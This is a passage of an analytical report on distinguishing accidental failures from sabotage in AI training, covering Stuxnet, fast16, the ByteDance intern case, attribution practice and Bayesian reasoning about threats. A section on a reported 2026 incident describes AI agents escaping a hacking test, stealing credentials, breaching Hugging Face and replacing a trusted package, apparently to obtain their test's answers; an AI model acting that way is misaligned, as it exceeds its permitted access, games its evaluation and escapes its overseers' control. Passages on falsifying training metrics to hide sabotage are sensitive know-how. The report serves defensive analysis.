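### Why it passed for a fault

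People usually give four reasons why the attack stayed hidden: the centrifuges often broke anyway, the damage stayed within the expected range, the instruments gave false readings, and nobody expected an attack. The evidence from Natanz supports some of these reasons better than others, and some apply to AI training more than others do.

Technicians at Natanz routinely replaced broken centrifuges, so one more breakage needed no special explanation. Failure is even more routine in AI training. Meta's Llama 3 run, for example, stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Automated repair can also undo the effects of an attack without anyone investigating the cause. But a lasting rise in failures would probably show up in a developer's records.

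The damage from Stuxnet was only partly within the expected range. At the highest normal rate, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 870 a year, or roughly 430 in six months. Iran appears to have lost about 1,000 in a few months, which Albright and colleagues say exceeded expectations. The number of failures was abnormal by early 2010, but each was of a familiar kind. A cluster of familiar failures suggests an ordinary cause, such as a bad batch of parts, and the cause usually is ordinary, as with the firmware bug at Meta.

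A saboteur of AI training could keep the damage within the normal range of failures more easily than Stuxnet's creators did, by lowering the quality of the model instead of breaking machines. Inspectors could count missing centrifuges from outside the control system, while nobody can directly measure how much higher a model would have scored on a test if its training had gone properly. Developers predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones, but a modest shortfall has many innocent explanations.

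Engineers monitor a training run through numbers that the run's own software calculates and records, so an intruder with enough control of that software could sabotage the run and falsify the record. Even accurate measurements can miss damage. Ma and colleagues found that faulty servers changed a model's weights while the loss stayed almost the same. Research on poisoned training data has shown that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave on inputs that an attacker has chosen.

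AI developers can replay a stretch of training to see whether a problem recurs, which Iran could not do with its centrifuges. This requires a checkpoint from before the damage, machines that the attacker has not reached, and software that gives the same result each time. If a run looks healthy, developers also have no apparent reason to spend scarce computing power on the test.

**No expectation of attack.** This fits Natanz worst, because foreign governments had spent years disrupting Iran's purchases of nuclear equipment, and Iran knew it. But its engineers apparently did not expect malicious software inside a control system with no internet connection. AI developers have been warned since 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* named degrading training runs as a means of sabotage. But an engineer can't tell from a general warning which of the day's failures to investigate, and investigating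 all of them would be expensive. If Sanger's sources are right, Iran suffered a similar loss when it shut down 164 centrifuges because a few had failed.

### Malware that falsified calculations

Stuxnet broke equipment, so it left physical evidence even when the readings were false. An older piece of malware, fast16, had a target closer to AI training. According to The Hacker News (2026), it mainly targeted software for high-precision calculations and altered the results. The security firm SentinelOne described fast16 in April 2026 and dated it to 2005, about five years before Stuxnet was discovered. A news article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says the consequences could range from faulty research results to catastrophic damage to real equipment.

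Independent analysis supports the main technical finding. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examined the part of the malware that targets physics simulations and called the tampering "very real". The malware's origin and purpose are less certain. Schneier on Security says that it is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that the attackers used it against Iran. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, from the Chinese security firm Antiy, criticizes SentinelOne's disclosure. Suspicion about the motives for publishing does not undermine Reversemode's examination of the code.

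An altered calculation can be harder to recognise as sabotage than a broken machine. If engineers simulate a new part, build it and see it fail, they may blame the materials, the manufacturing or their own theory before they suspect the computer. They can at least compare the simulation with a physical test. AI developers have no equivalent, because they can only find out what a model's weights should be by training it.

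Fast16 could also spread through a network. SentinelOne researchers Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade believe the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". If every computer on a site makes the same mistake, an engineer who repeats a calculation on a second machine gets the same wrong answer and takes it as confirmation.

AI developers can check for faulty chips by repeating suspicious steps, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. This works well when one chip is defective and another is sound. It would work less well if the fault lay in software that both chips were running, whether the cause was sabotage or an accidental bug like the one in PyTorch that affected OpenAI's GPT-4.5. To catch tampering with shared software, a developer would have to repeat the calculation with software from a different, trustworthy source. Even then, small numerical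 differences between the two versions might hide a subtle attack.

SentinelOne dates the fast16 malware to more than 20 years before the public report on it. During that time, a victim could have blamed wrong results on ordinary error. It is not known whether anyone did, because the malware's existence proves only what its makers were able to attempt.

### The ByteDance intern

In the closest known case in AI training, ByteDance told its staff that an intern in its commercial products and technology department had written and altered code to attack his own team's training jobs in June and July 2024. It said he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* relays this notice and cites a Chinese news report, according to which the intern planted destructive code in a shared model, training results then swung between good and bad, and the company's machine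 learning engineers could not find the cause.

Ordinary faults can cause swings of this kind too. The interference began in June and ByteDance dismissed the intern in August, so the search for a technical cause lasted at most about three months. People who claimed to be his former colleagues said he had attacked the cluster's code for two months, harmed nearly 30 employees and wasted almost a quarter's work. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* reproduces their statement, which nobody has independently verified. According to Fortune (2024), social media posts alleged that he had sat in on meetings about the trouble and pretended to know nothing. If that is true, he could have learned which explanations his colleagues were considering and how close they were to the right one.

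The intern, Tian Keyu, at first denied everything. He said he had left the company after finishing a research paper, and that somebody else had then altered the code and framed him. He also complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours. am730's *TikTok母企字節跳動實習生向AI訓練模型「投毒」被炒 否認損失慘重* reports that an internal investigation nevertheless identified him as the person responsible. The supposed colleagues said "records and reviews" proved it, but ByteDance does not appear to have explained publicly how it traced the erratic results to him. A company investigating its own intern can usually consult login records, earlier versions of the code and other employees. It would have much less evidence if it traced the changes to a computer in another country.

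According to rumours posted in October 2024, the attack affected more than 8,000 chips and cost over ten million dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had affected one research project, not its commercial services or main language models. ByteDance had an interest in minimising the damage and the people spreading the story had an interest in exaggerating it, and no independent estimate of the loss is available.

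In November 2024 ByteDance sued Tian in a Beijing court. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report that the company demanded eight million yuan in compensation, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that such a large claim against an intern was unusual in China.

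The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, when Bloomberg profiled Tian's new AI company. According to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays the profile, the court found that he had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages. Tian now admits that he acted wrongly, but his version is milder than the company's. He says he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and calls this tit for tat. ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about his dismissal.

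Shutting down a program stops the job, and its owner notices. It would not normally make a model's results swing from good to bad, and it would be unlikely to puzzle a team of specialists for weeks. The reported symptoms therefore fit ByteDance's accusation of altered code better than they fit Tian's account. But the description of those symptoms comes from press reports that name no witness, and a ruling on breach of contract does not by itself show that the court accepted the company's version of the sabotage. More than two years after the events, the public record does not establish exactly what Tian did.

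### When the culprit says it was a mistake

In another Chinese case, investigators knew who had caused the damage but disagreed about whether it was an accident. In September 2024 an engineer at a Beijing company, whom the authorities named only as Wang, logged in to a group of servers that his department no longer had permission to use. He entered a command that deleted another department's files and went home. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that 17 hours passed before maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material collected over several years, and its AI training had stopped.

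Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors rejected this explanation because of his messages to an acquaintance named Gao, whom he had promised access to the company's computing power. More than a month after the deletion, Wang wrote to Gao that he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had cleared the files to make room for Gao's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

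The server's records could show which account had entered the command and when, but not why. Without Wang's messages, his excuse would have been much harder to disprove. The prosecutors' explanation falls between an accident and sabotage, because Wang deleted the files on purpose but did so for the storage space, with no apparent wish to harm the company's AI work.

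## How investigators separate a fault from an attack and identify the attacker

When a training run goes wrong, engineers look for a fault first because they nearly always find one. If the usual explanations fail, security staff may start looking for an intruder. If they find one, someone still has to identify them. Engineers can often explain a fault within hours or days, but naming an attacker can take months or years and may need a government's help.

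### Testing the run

In the earlier example, a run stops improving in its sixth week, and restarting from a recent checkpoint does not help. Engineers look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the problem goes away. They might load an older checkpoint and train again with the same data and code. If the model stalls at the same point, the cause is probably in the data, code or settings, because a random hardware error would rarely recur at the same step. If the model now trains normally, something temporary went wrong, such as a chip that made mistakes when it got hot. Sabotage could produce either result, because poisoned data would stall the run every time, but the run would work again if the saboteur had since stopped.

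Older checkpoints also help engineers find when the damage began. A developer that saved one every hour for six weeks would have about 1,000. Engineers could test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the start of the problem, and repeat until they had narrowed the start to a single hour, which would take about ten tests. They could then look up what changed in that hour, such as new code, a replacement server or an unusual login. But each test might take days, because a damaged model can train normally for a while before it stalls. The developer may also have deleted most of the checkpoints to save space.

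To test the hardware, engineers swap chips or servers and repeat the same calculation on different machines. If the errors stay with one server whatever work it does, that server is at fault. Google repeated steps in the Gemini 2.5 run for the same purpose. But a chip with a manufacturing defect and a chip whose built-in software has been altered could fail the test in the same way. To tell them apart, engineers would have to compare that software with the manufacturer's original. The test also misses any error that the machines share, as with fast16.

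These comparisons work best when a healthy run repeats exactly, and most large runs don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and to 1 if it subtracts first. When thousands of chips combine their gradients, the order can vary from one run to the next. The differences carry over into the next step and grow until two healthy runs have visibly different weights.

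When a replay differs from the original, an engineer therefore can't tell straight away whether the cause is corruption or rounding, but can check whether the difference is larger than normal. A developer could measure the normal range by training the same model several times, but this would cost too much for its largest models. The range for those models is therefore unknown, and sabotage that stays within it would pass the test. Fixing the order of every operation, as Ma and colleagues did on a single server, avoids the problem, but doing so across a whole cluster is harder and usually slows training.

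Engineers can also check whether anyone has changed the software. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each program file, and the code stays the same as long as the file does. If the hash on a server differs from that of the approved version, the program has changed. The change may still be innocent, as when a diagnostic program at ByteDance removed a speed setting. A matching hash doesn't rule out sabotage, because a saboteur may have got a harmful change into the approved version. The version history normally shows which account made each change and when. It can't show whether a mistake was deliberate, and a skilled saboteur would make a harmful change look like carelessness.

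The best evidence for an accident is a specific fault that explains all the symptoms. If engineers can reproduce the symptoms on a clean machine and fixing the fault removes them, there is little reason to keep looking. OpenAI's torch.sum bug came close to this standard, and an attacker targeting one user would be unlikely to use a bug that affects thousands of unrelated users.

### Looking for an intruder

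Access logs record which accounts logged in, from where, and often what they did. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) explain that investigations usually begin with "indicators of compromise", such as the address of a server that hackers have used before, the hash of a known malicious program, or a pattern of behaviour typical of a particular group. The first two only help against tools that somebody has already seen, so they would miss an attacker who builds new ones for a single target.

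Logs can also be misleading. An intruder using a stolen password looks like the employee it belongs to, so investigators have to ask the employee whether the activity was theirs. Some intruders also change the times recorded in log files, although Rid and Buchanan say this is difficult and much less common than simpler ways of hiding. Repairs can destroy evidence too. If an automated system has wiped and restarted a server, investigators who arrive a month later may find nothing on it. They need a copy of the machine's contents from before the repair, but the developer wants to start using the chips again.

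A search that finds no intruder does not prove that the failure was an accident. If investigators found traces in 70 out of 100 real attacks, for example, they would still miss the other 30. Nobody knows the true figure. The engineers at Natanz seem to have searched for an intruder and found nothing.

Many incidents are never investigated. According to Rid and Buchanan, the amount of damage often determines how much effort goes into an investigation, and a company that sees no obvious harm may do little or nothing. A training run that produces a slightly disappointing model causes no obvious harm. An investigation can also start when an intelligence agency warns of an attack before the victim has noticed anything. Such a warning would give a developer reason to examine a run that seemed healthy.

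An intruder's presence doesn't prove sabotage. Spies have good reasons to be inside an AI developer's network whether or not its training is going well. Rid and Buchanan point out that intruders sometimes cause damage by accident while exploring a system they don't fully understand. A small power cut after a break-in could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or a spy's mistake. Investigators of a failed training run would have to show that the intruder reached the relevant machines before the trouble began and changed something that could have caused it.

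### From traces to a culprit

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan wrote their article at King's College London, and scholars of cyber conflict still cite it widely. They argue that investigators attribute an attack by reducing uncertainty on three levels, often returning to one level after working on another. They reject the idea that attribution is a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The last column of the table applies these three levels to AI training.

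| Level | Main question | Typical evidence | In a damaged training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the attack work? | Malicious code, the way in, servers the attackers used, their mistakes | Altered training code and the account that installed it |
| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and what did it require? | Skill, preparation, inside knowledge, links to earlier attacks | Knowledge of the developer's private software; access to a similar cluster for testing |
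| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | Damage, motive, political context, secret intelligence | Who gains from the delay; intercepted conversations |

Investigators are usually less certain about the questions lower in the table. They can often work out from traces how an intruder got in, but they can rarely infer a motive from code. A government deciding how to respond cares most about the strategic question, and its answer depends most on judgement.

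Technical clues also differ in strength. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that activity on the group's servers dropped at night, at weekends and over lunch, Shanghai time. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky linked a spying operation called Careto to Spanish speakers partly because of slang in its files. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue worth collecting but easy to fake. Shared code is better evidence if few people have access to it. Investigators concluded that the same people had written Stuxnet and Duqu, a later spying program, because the two shared key parts that were not widely available.

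The most convincing published evidence has generally come from mistakes that a careful attacker would avoid. In one case, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike started with a nickname that a hacker used in several break-ins. Registration records connected the nickname to a person whose online photo album included a folder called "office". Details in the pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

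On the operational level, investigators ask who could have carried out the attack. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed information about the motors at Natanz and probably had IR-1 centrifuges to practise on, which ruled out almost everyone except a few governments. Sabotaging a training run could require similar knowledge of a developer's private software, which would narrow the list of suspects but still include employees. Rid and Buchanan say that insiders were the most common culprits in the few known cases of successful, deliberate sabotage of industrial control systems. Evidence of expert preparation could therefore suggest a foreign state, a disgruntled employee, or a state that has recruited an employee.

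Governments have an advantage at the strategic level because they can draw on more than computer records. In 1998 the FBI began investigating Moonlight Maze, a long series of break-ins at the Pentagon, NASA and American universities. The digital traces were not enough to identify the attacker, so military intelligence officers also used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspicious buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call reasonable certainty. An AI company has no such sources, so it would probably have to rely on its government to identify the attacker, and that government may itself be a rival of the suspected country.

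Investigators also tend to find the culprit they expect. In an invented example from Rid and Buchanan, Saudi investigators discover that a few Shia activists in their own country carried out a cyberattack, and assume that Iran ordered it even though the evidence does not fully support this. Rid and Buchanan recommend that senior officials press for other explanations and, if the stakes are high enough, that a second team go through the whole case again.

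The investigation produces an estimate whose strength depends on the investigators' skill, the time available and how careful the attacker was. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a crisis, political events may move faster than the investigation.

The two authors are optimistic on the whole. They argue that attackers reliably make mistakes and that "the perfect cyber attack is as elusive as the perfect crime". But almost all their examples come from reports that security companies chose to publish, when somebody had noticed an attack and felt sure enough of the explanation. These examples can't show how often attackers go undetected or unidentified.

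### Two wrong suspects

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified American military computers. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors, and some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. American officials suspected Iraq of trying to disrupt the military build-up. The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, led instead to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had guided them. They had exploited a well-known weakness in the computers' operating system.

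The teenagers had routed their connections through other people's computers, as hackers often do, and the crisis made one of those locations look significant. Nobody had planted evidence against Iraq. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, officials had a weak technical clue and relied on political context to interpret it. They did not retaliate, and FBI agents searched the Californians' homes before the end of the month. The same mistake could have had far worse consequences if the break-ins had done serious damage or the investigation had taken longer.

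Twenty years later, attackers tried to mislead investigators. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware later named Olympic Destroyer took down the Games' website and wireless networks. Some security researchers found similarities to the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and others saw links to Chinese groups. North Korea was an easy suspect because of its long conflict with the South.

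Kaspersky's researchers then examined the strongest link to Lazarus. Many Windows programs contain a small block of data recording the tools used to build them. Olympic Destroyer's block was identical to one in an older Lazarus program, but the rest of the file showed that it was built with different tools. Somebody had copied the block from the older program, though the evidence did not reveal who. The mismatch was strong evidence of a false flag, meaning an attack disguised as someone else's, because it is very hard to explain how the block could match the older program by accident and still contradict the rest of the file.

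About two weeks after the ceremony, anonymous American officials told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible for the attack. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred its athletes from competing under the Russian flag because of doping. In October 2020, the United States charged Russian intelligence officers with this attack and others.

Olympic Destroyer weakens the case for relying on rare code, one of the better kinds of evidence on Rid and Buchanan's list. Rare code helps identify its authors only while nobody else can copy it, and anyone can copy it once a security firm has shared a sample. States can also hide their involvement by delegating attacks to hackers outside government. *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses this practice and the false positives that technical methods can produce. If such a hacker sabotaged a training run,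 investigators might identify the hacker and still not know whether a state had ordered the attack.

### What agencies know and what they can show

Attribution of cyber attacks has improved since the 1990s. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at it, often with help from private companies, and have attributed much of the significant activity, though the work remains tedious. Companies now publish detailed reports and compete to produce better ones, so several teams may examine the same malware. The combined analysis of Stuxnet, in which different firms examined different parts of the code, was an early success.

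The public still sees only a small part of what agencies know. Intercepted messages and human sources can be the best evidence of who ordered an attack, but a government that reveals them may lose them. This can delay criminal charges, as the Olympic Destroyer case suggests. American officials were confident enough to brief a newspaper within about two weeks of the attack, but the charges came 32 months after it.

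Rid and Buchanan describe two cases that differ in how much detail American officials made public. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, spoke about a virus that had disabled computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and a few paragraphs later about Iran's activities in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, but Panetta gave no evidence of a link. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers were far more specific about the victims and the stolen files. Even so, they contained less technical detail than a report on the officers' unit that the security company Mandiant had published 15 months earlier.

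The two authors recommend more openness, because details make an accusation more credible, let outsiders correct it and help other potential victims defend themselves. They also admit that attackers learn from what investigators publish. To prove that somebody had corrupted an AI training run, a developer might also have to disclose how it trains its models, which it keeps secret from competitors and foreign governments. If it withheld those details, other countries might have to take the accusation largely on trust, and the accused state could easily deny it.

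### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it investigated a serious attack that turned out to come from another American AI company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking many actions on its own. The system got in with a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems.

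The company already knew a lot about how the attack had worked. It had recovered more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI to analyse them in hours instead of the days people would usually need. Commercial AI models refused the analysis because the material looked like hacking, so the company ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

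Hugging Face named no suspect and reported the case to law enforcement. The agents were mainly running on an unreleased model inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face did not know this and wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an openly available one without restrictions. Early coverage repeated these possibilities. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, for example, referred to "attackers" who had relied on one kind of model or the other. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* mentions "days of speculation", but this does not seem to have led to any public accusation against a government. One published clue was consistent with the true source, since Hugging Face had noticed that the agents' software seemed to come from security research, although criminals could have used such software too.

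OpenAI did not at first connect the attack with its own work. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to a test of its models' hacking skills, but nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face.

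The link emerged the next day. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. While investigating that breach, it had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

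Each of these matches would have been weaker alone. Some of the passwords the agents used had been public online, so two unrelated hackers could have found them. The server name could have meant that an outsider had broken into OpenAI and relayed the attack through its computers, a method the teenagers used in Solar Sunrise. OpenAI could rule this out because it had records of its own tests. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two companies' first accounts of the attack differed considerably. OpenAI described how the agents had escaped, and Hugging Face described how they had got into its systems.

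The investigators found the source only four days after the disclosure, but that is a poor guide to how fast they would identify a hostile state. The company responsible contacted the victim, shared its findings and admitted its role, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face might have had only a server name and no way to tell whether OpenAI was the culprit or another victim.

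OpenAI could also have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 4 July an internal server that supplied software to the agents failed under heavy traffic. An overloaded server is a routine fault, but staff who examined this one found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

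### Attacks that nobody ordered

The agents searched for weaknesses, stole credentials and hid data, as a human attacker would, but no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Their actions were neither a technical fault nor a decision by a state. Hugging Face inferred from logs of the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the answers to their test, an analysis quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had given them.

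Experts disagree about how far the agents acted on their own. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, says people had switched off the safeguards and the system followed its instructions. Those instructions called for complex attacks. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, says that, as far as anyone can tell, the agents carried out the hack by themselves. The two views are compatible. OpenAI was responsible for running a dangerous test in a setting that failed to contain it, but it did not intend to attack another company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent.

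AI agents make some established methods of attribution less reliable. Stuxnet's use of four or five zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) helped convince investigators that a state was behind it. OpenAI's agents also found and used several zero-days while trying to score well on a test. Great technical skill is therefore weaker evidence of a government's involvement than it was in 2010. Working hours and slang may also reveal less about an attacker's identity when software does the work.

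A developer's own agents could damage its training. OpenAI's agents replaced the contents of a trusted software package in the company's internal store but kept the package's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run the altered version. If a training job had loaded a similarly altered package, engineers would have found tampered software inside their network and could reasonably have suspected a foreign intruder.

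If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, American investigators might have traced them to the right servers and still misunderstood what happened. China could have truthfully said that nobody ordered the attack, but few people in Washington would have had a reason to believe it. A state that had ordered one could say the same thing. The developer's internal records would be the best way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, but the accused side would control them.

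## How a declared threat changes the reading of the same evidence

Two investigators can study the same logs, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether someone sabotaged a training run, because they started with different beliefs about how common sabotage is. A rival's public threat shifts those beliefs before anything goes wrong with the run.

### Bayes' rule and a suspicious login

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 20, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

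posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of sabotage before anyone weighs the evidence in the case, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was sabotage than if there was none.

In an invented example, a training run fails and the usual tests don't explain why. Security staff then discover that someone logged in to the cluster from an unfamiliar address the night before. They would find such a login in 20% of sabotage cases and, because employees sometimes travel or work at odd hours, in 2% of ordinary failures. The likelihood ratio is then 20 / 2 = 10.

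If the developer believes that 1 unexplained failure in 1,000 is sabotage, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the login raises them to 10 to 999, a probability of 10 / 1,009, or about 1%. Suppose instead that a month earlier a rival state had declared a policy of sabotaging AI projects, and the developer had raised its prior probability to 1 in 20. The prior odds are then 1 to 19, and the same login raises them to 10 to 19, a probability of 10 / 29, or about 34%. The developer would probably keep looking for a fault at 1%, but it might call its government at 34%.

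The next table gives the probability of sabotage for other priors and other strengths of evidence.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Prior 1 in 1,000 | Prior 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence fits both explanations equally well) | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 98% |

A developer that initially put the probability of sabotage at 1 in 1,000 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to become 95% sure of it. If a declared threat raised that initial probability to 1 in 20, the developer would need a ratio of only about 360, which is lower by a factor of more than 50.

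Likelihood ratios from separate clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. Suppose the staff also find an unexplained change to the training code, with its own likelihood ratio of 10. If the two clues were independent, their combined ratio would be 100. But an employee who worked late from a hotel and made a careless change would account for both, so the combined ratio is much lower.

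### Four false alarms in every run

A developer can't investigate hundreds of failures by hand, so it would need an automated test to pick out the suspicious ones. If a run has 400 faults, roughly as many as Meta's Llama 3 run had, and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, each run would produce four false alarms on average, and fewer than 2% of runs would have none. If the test also catches every real attack, and one run in 20 contains an attack, 20 runs would produce about 80 false alarms and one real detection.

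Alarms from a test like this are nearly always wrong, even though its likelihood ratio is 100, because attacks are so rare. Ignoring that rarity is the "base-rate fallacy", which Axelsson (2000) worked through for ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both can wrongly flag at most about one harmless event in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be genuine. If it flags one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine.

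Catching more intrusions helps much less than cutting false alarms. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, 58% of alarms are genuine if the detector misses 30% of intrusions, compared with 66% if it misses none. Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, since nobody has published a sabotage rate for training runs.

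The screening example also shows that a threat should raise suspicion only so far. If a developer applied the prior of 1 in 20 to all 400 faults, it would assume about 20 attacks in a single run. That prior might suit the few failures that the usual tests cannot explain, but it makes no sense for a chip that crashed with a familiar error message.

Too many false alarms eventually cause missed attacks. Axelsson took studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants to suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, although he knew of no such experiments in computer security. He also repeats old security lore that an intruder should strike during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security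 Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. A developer could likewise wait for a second clue, but an attacker who still had access would have more time to do damage.

### When nobody expects an attack

If the prior is close to zero, even good evidence makes little difference. Someone who puts the chance of sabotage at one in a million would still put it at only 0.1% after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Someone who considers sabotage impossible has prior odds of zero, which no evidence can change, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. The engineers at Natanz may have considered malicious software nearly impossible.

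A low prior also stops people from gathering evidence. Engineers who feel sure of a hardware fault see no reason to check who logged in the night before, and the lack of evidence then seems to confirm that nothing unusual happened.

People can also expect the wrong kind of attack. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage, which his command considered the main danger. Ten days later, Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a 1968 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, uses the case to show how a sender and receiver can understand the same words differently because they start from different assumptions. Similarly, an AI developer that had prepared for foreign hackers might overlook a disgruntled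 employee.

### How far a threat should change the prior

It is reasonable to think sabotage more likely after a rival has threatened it. The threat is evidence of intent, and a state that makes one has probably prepared some way to carry it out. We can only guess how much more likely sabotage becomes, because no government has declared such a policy, so there is no record of what follows. The 1 in 20 figure is only an illustration.

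Several things should limit how much a declared threat raises suspicion of sabotage. The threat may be a bluff, or the state may mean open attacks rather than covert sabotage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is aimed at bids for AI dominance, so a developer far behind the leaders has less reason to worry than one at the front. If deterrence worked as its supporters hope, projects would hold back and there would be little sabotage. The threat also makes one state the obvious suspect, so another state could attack and let it take the blame.

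A threat can also make the same clue weaker. After the declaration, the developer would probably watch its logins more closely and notice more innocent ones. In the invented example, suppose it now finds a suspicious login in 40% of sabotage cases and 10% of ordinary failures. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4. With a prior of 1 in 20, the probability of sabotage is then 4 / 23, or about 17%, half of what the developer would calculate with the old ratio.

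The opposite mistake is to count the threat twice, by raising the prior because of the declaration and then also treating the login as more suspicious because of it. If an investigator therefore treated a likelihood ratio of 10 as 50, the probability would rise from 34% to 72% with no new facts. The declaration could properly change the ratio if it provided information about method, for instance if the rival's known hackers always logged in from that region.

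Rehearsing an attack can raise suspicion without any evidence. According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text on the psychology of intelligence work, CIA analysts who work through an unlikely but important scenario usually take it a little more seriously afterward, and psychological experiments have found the same effect. The effect may be useful to people who had dismissed the danger. But a developer that runs sabotage drills after a rival's threat should expect its staff to suspect sabotage more often, whether or not it has become more common.

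How likely sabotage is and what to do about it are separate questions. A response is worth making if the probability of sabotage is higher than

cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + cost of failing to respond to a real attack).

If failing to respond to a real attack would do 200 times as much harm as searching the servers for nothing, the search is worthwhile at any probability of attack above about 0.5%. The developer should therefore search even before any threat, when the probability is 1%. If a false accusation against a foreign state would do as much harm as a missed attack, the government needs a probability above 50% to make the accusation, so 34% is too low.

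Jervis argues similarly in the 1968 article that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He adds that correcting this might not serve their interests, because they may reasonably fear mistaking a dangerous state for a friendly one more than creating needless tension with a harmless one. He also notes that they often feel they are "playing it safe" when they believe the worst as well as prepare for it. Preparing for the worst can be sensible even when it is unlikely, but believing it distorts every later judgement, including whether to retaliate.

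### Seeing a plan in an accident

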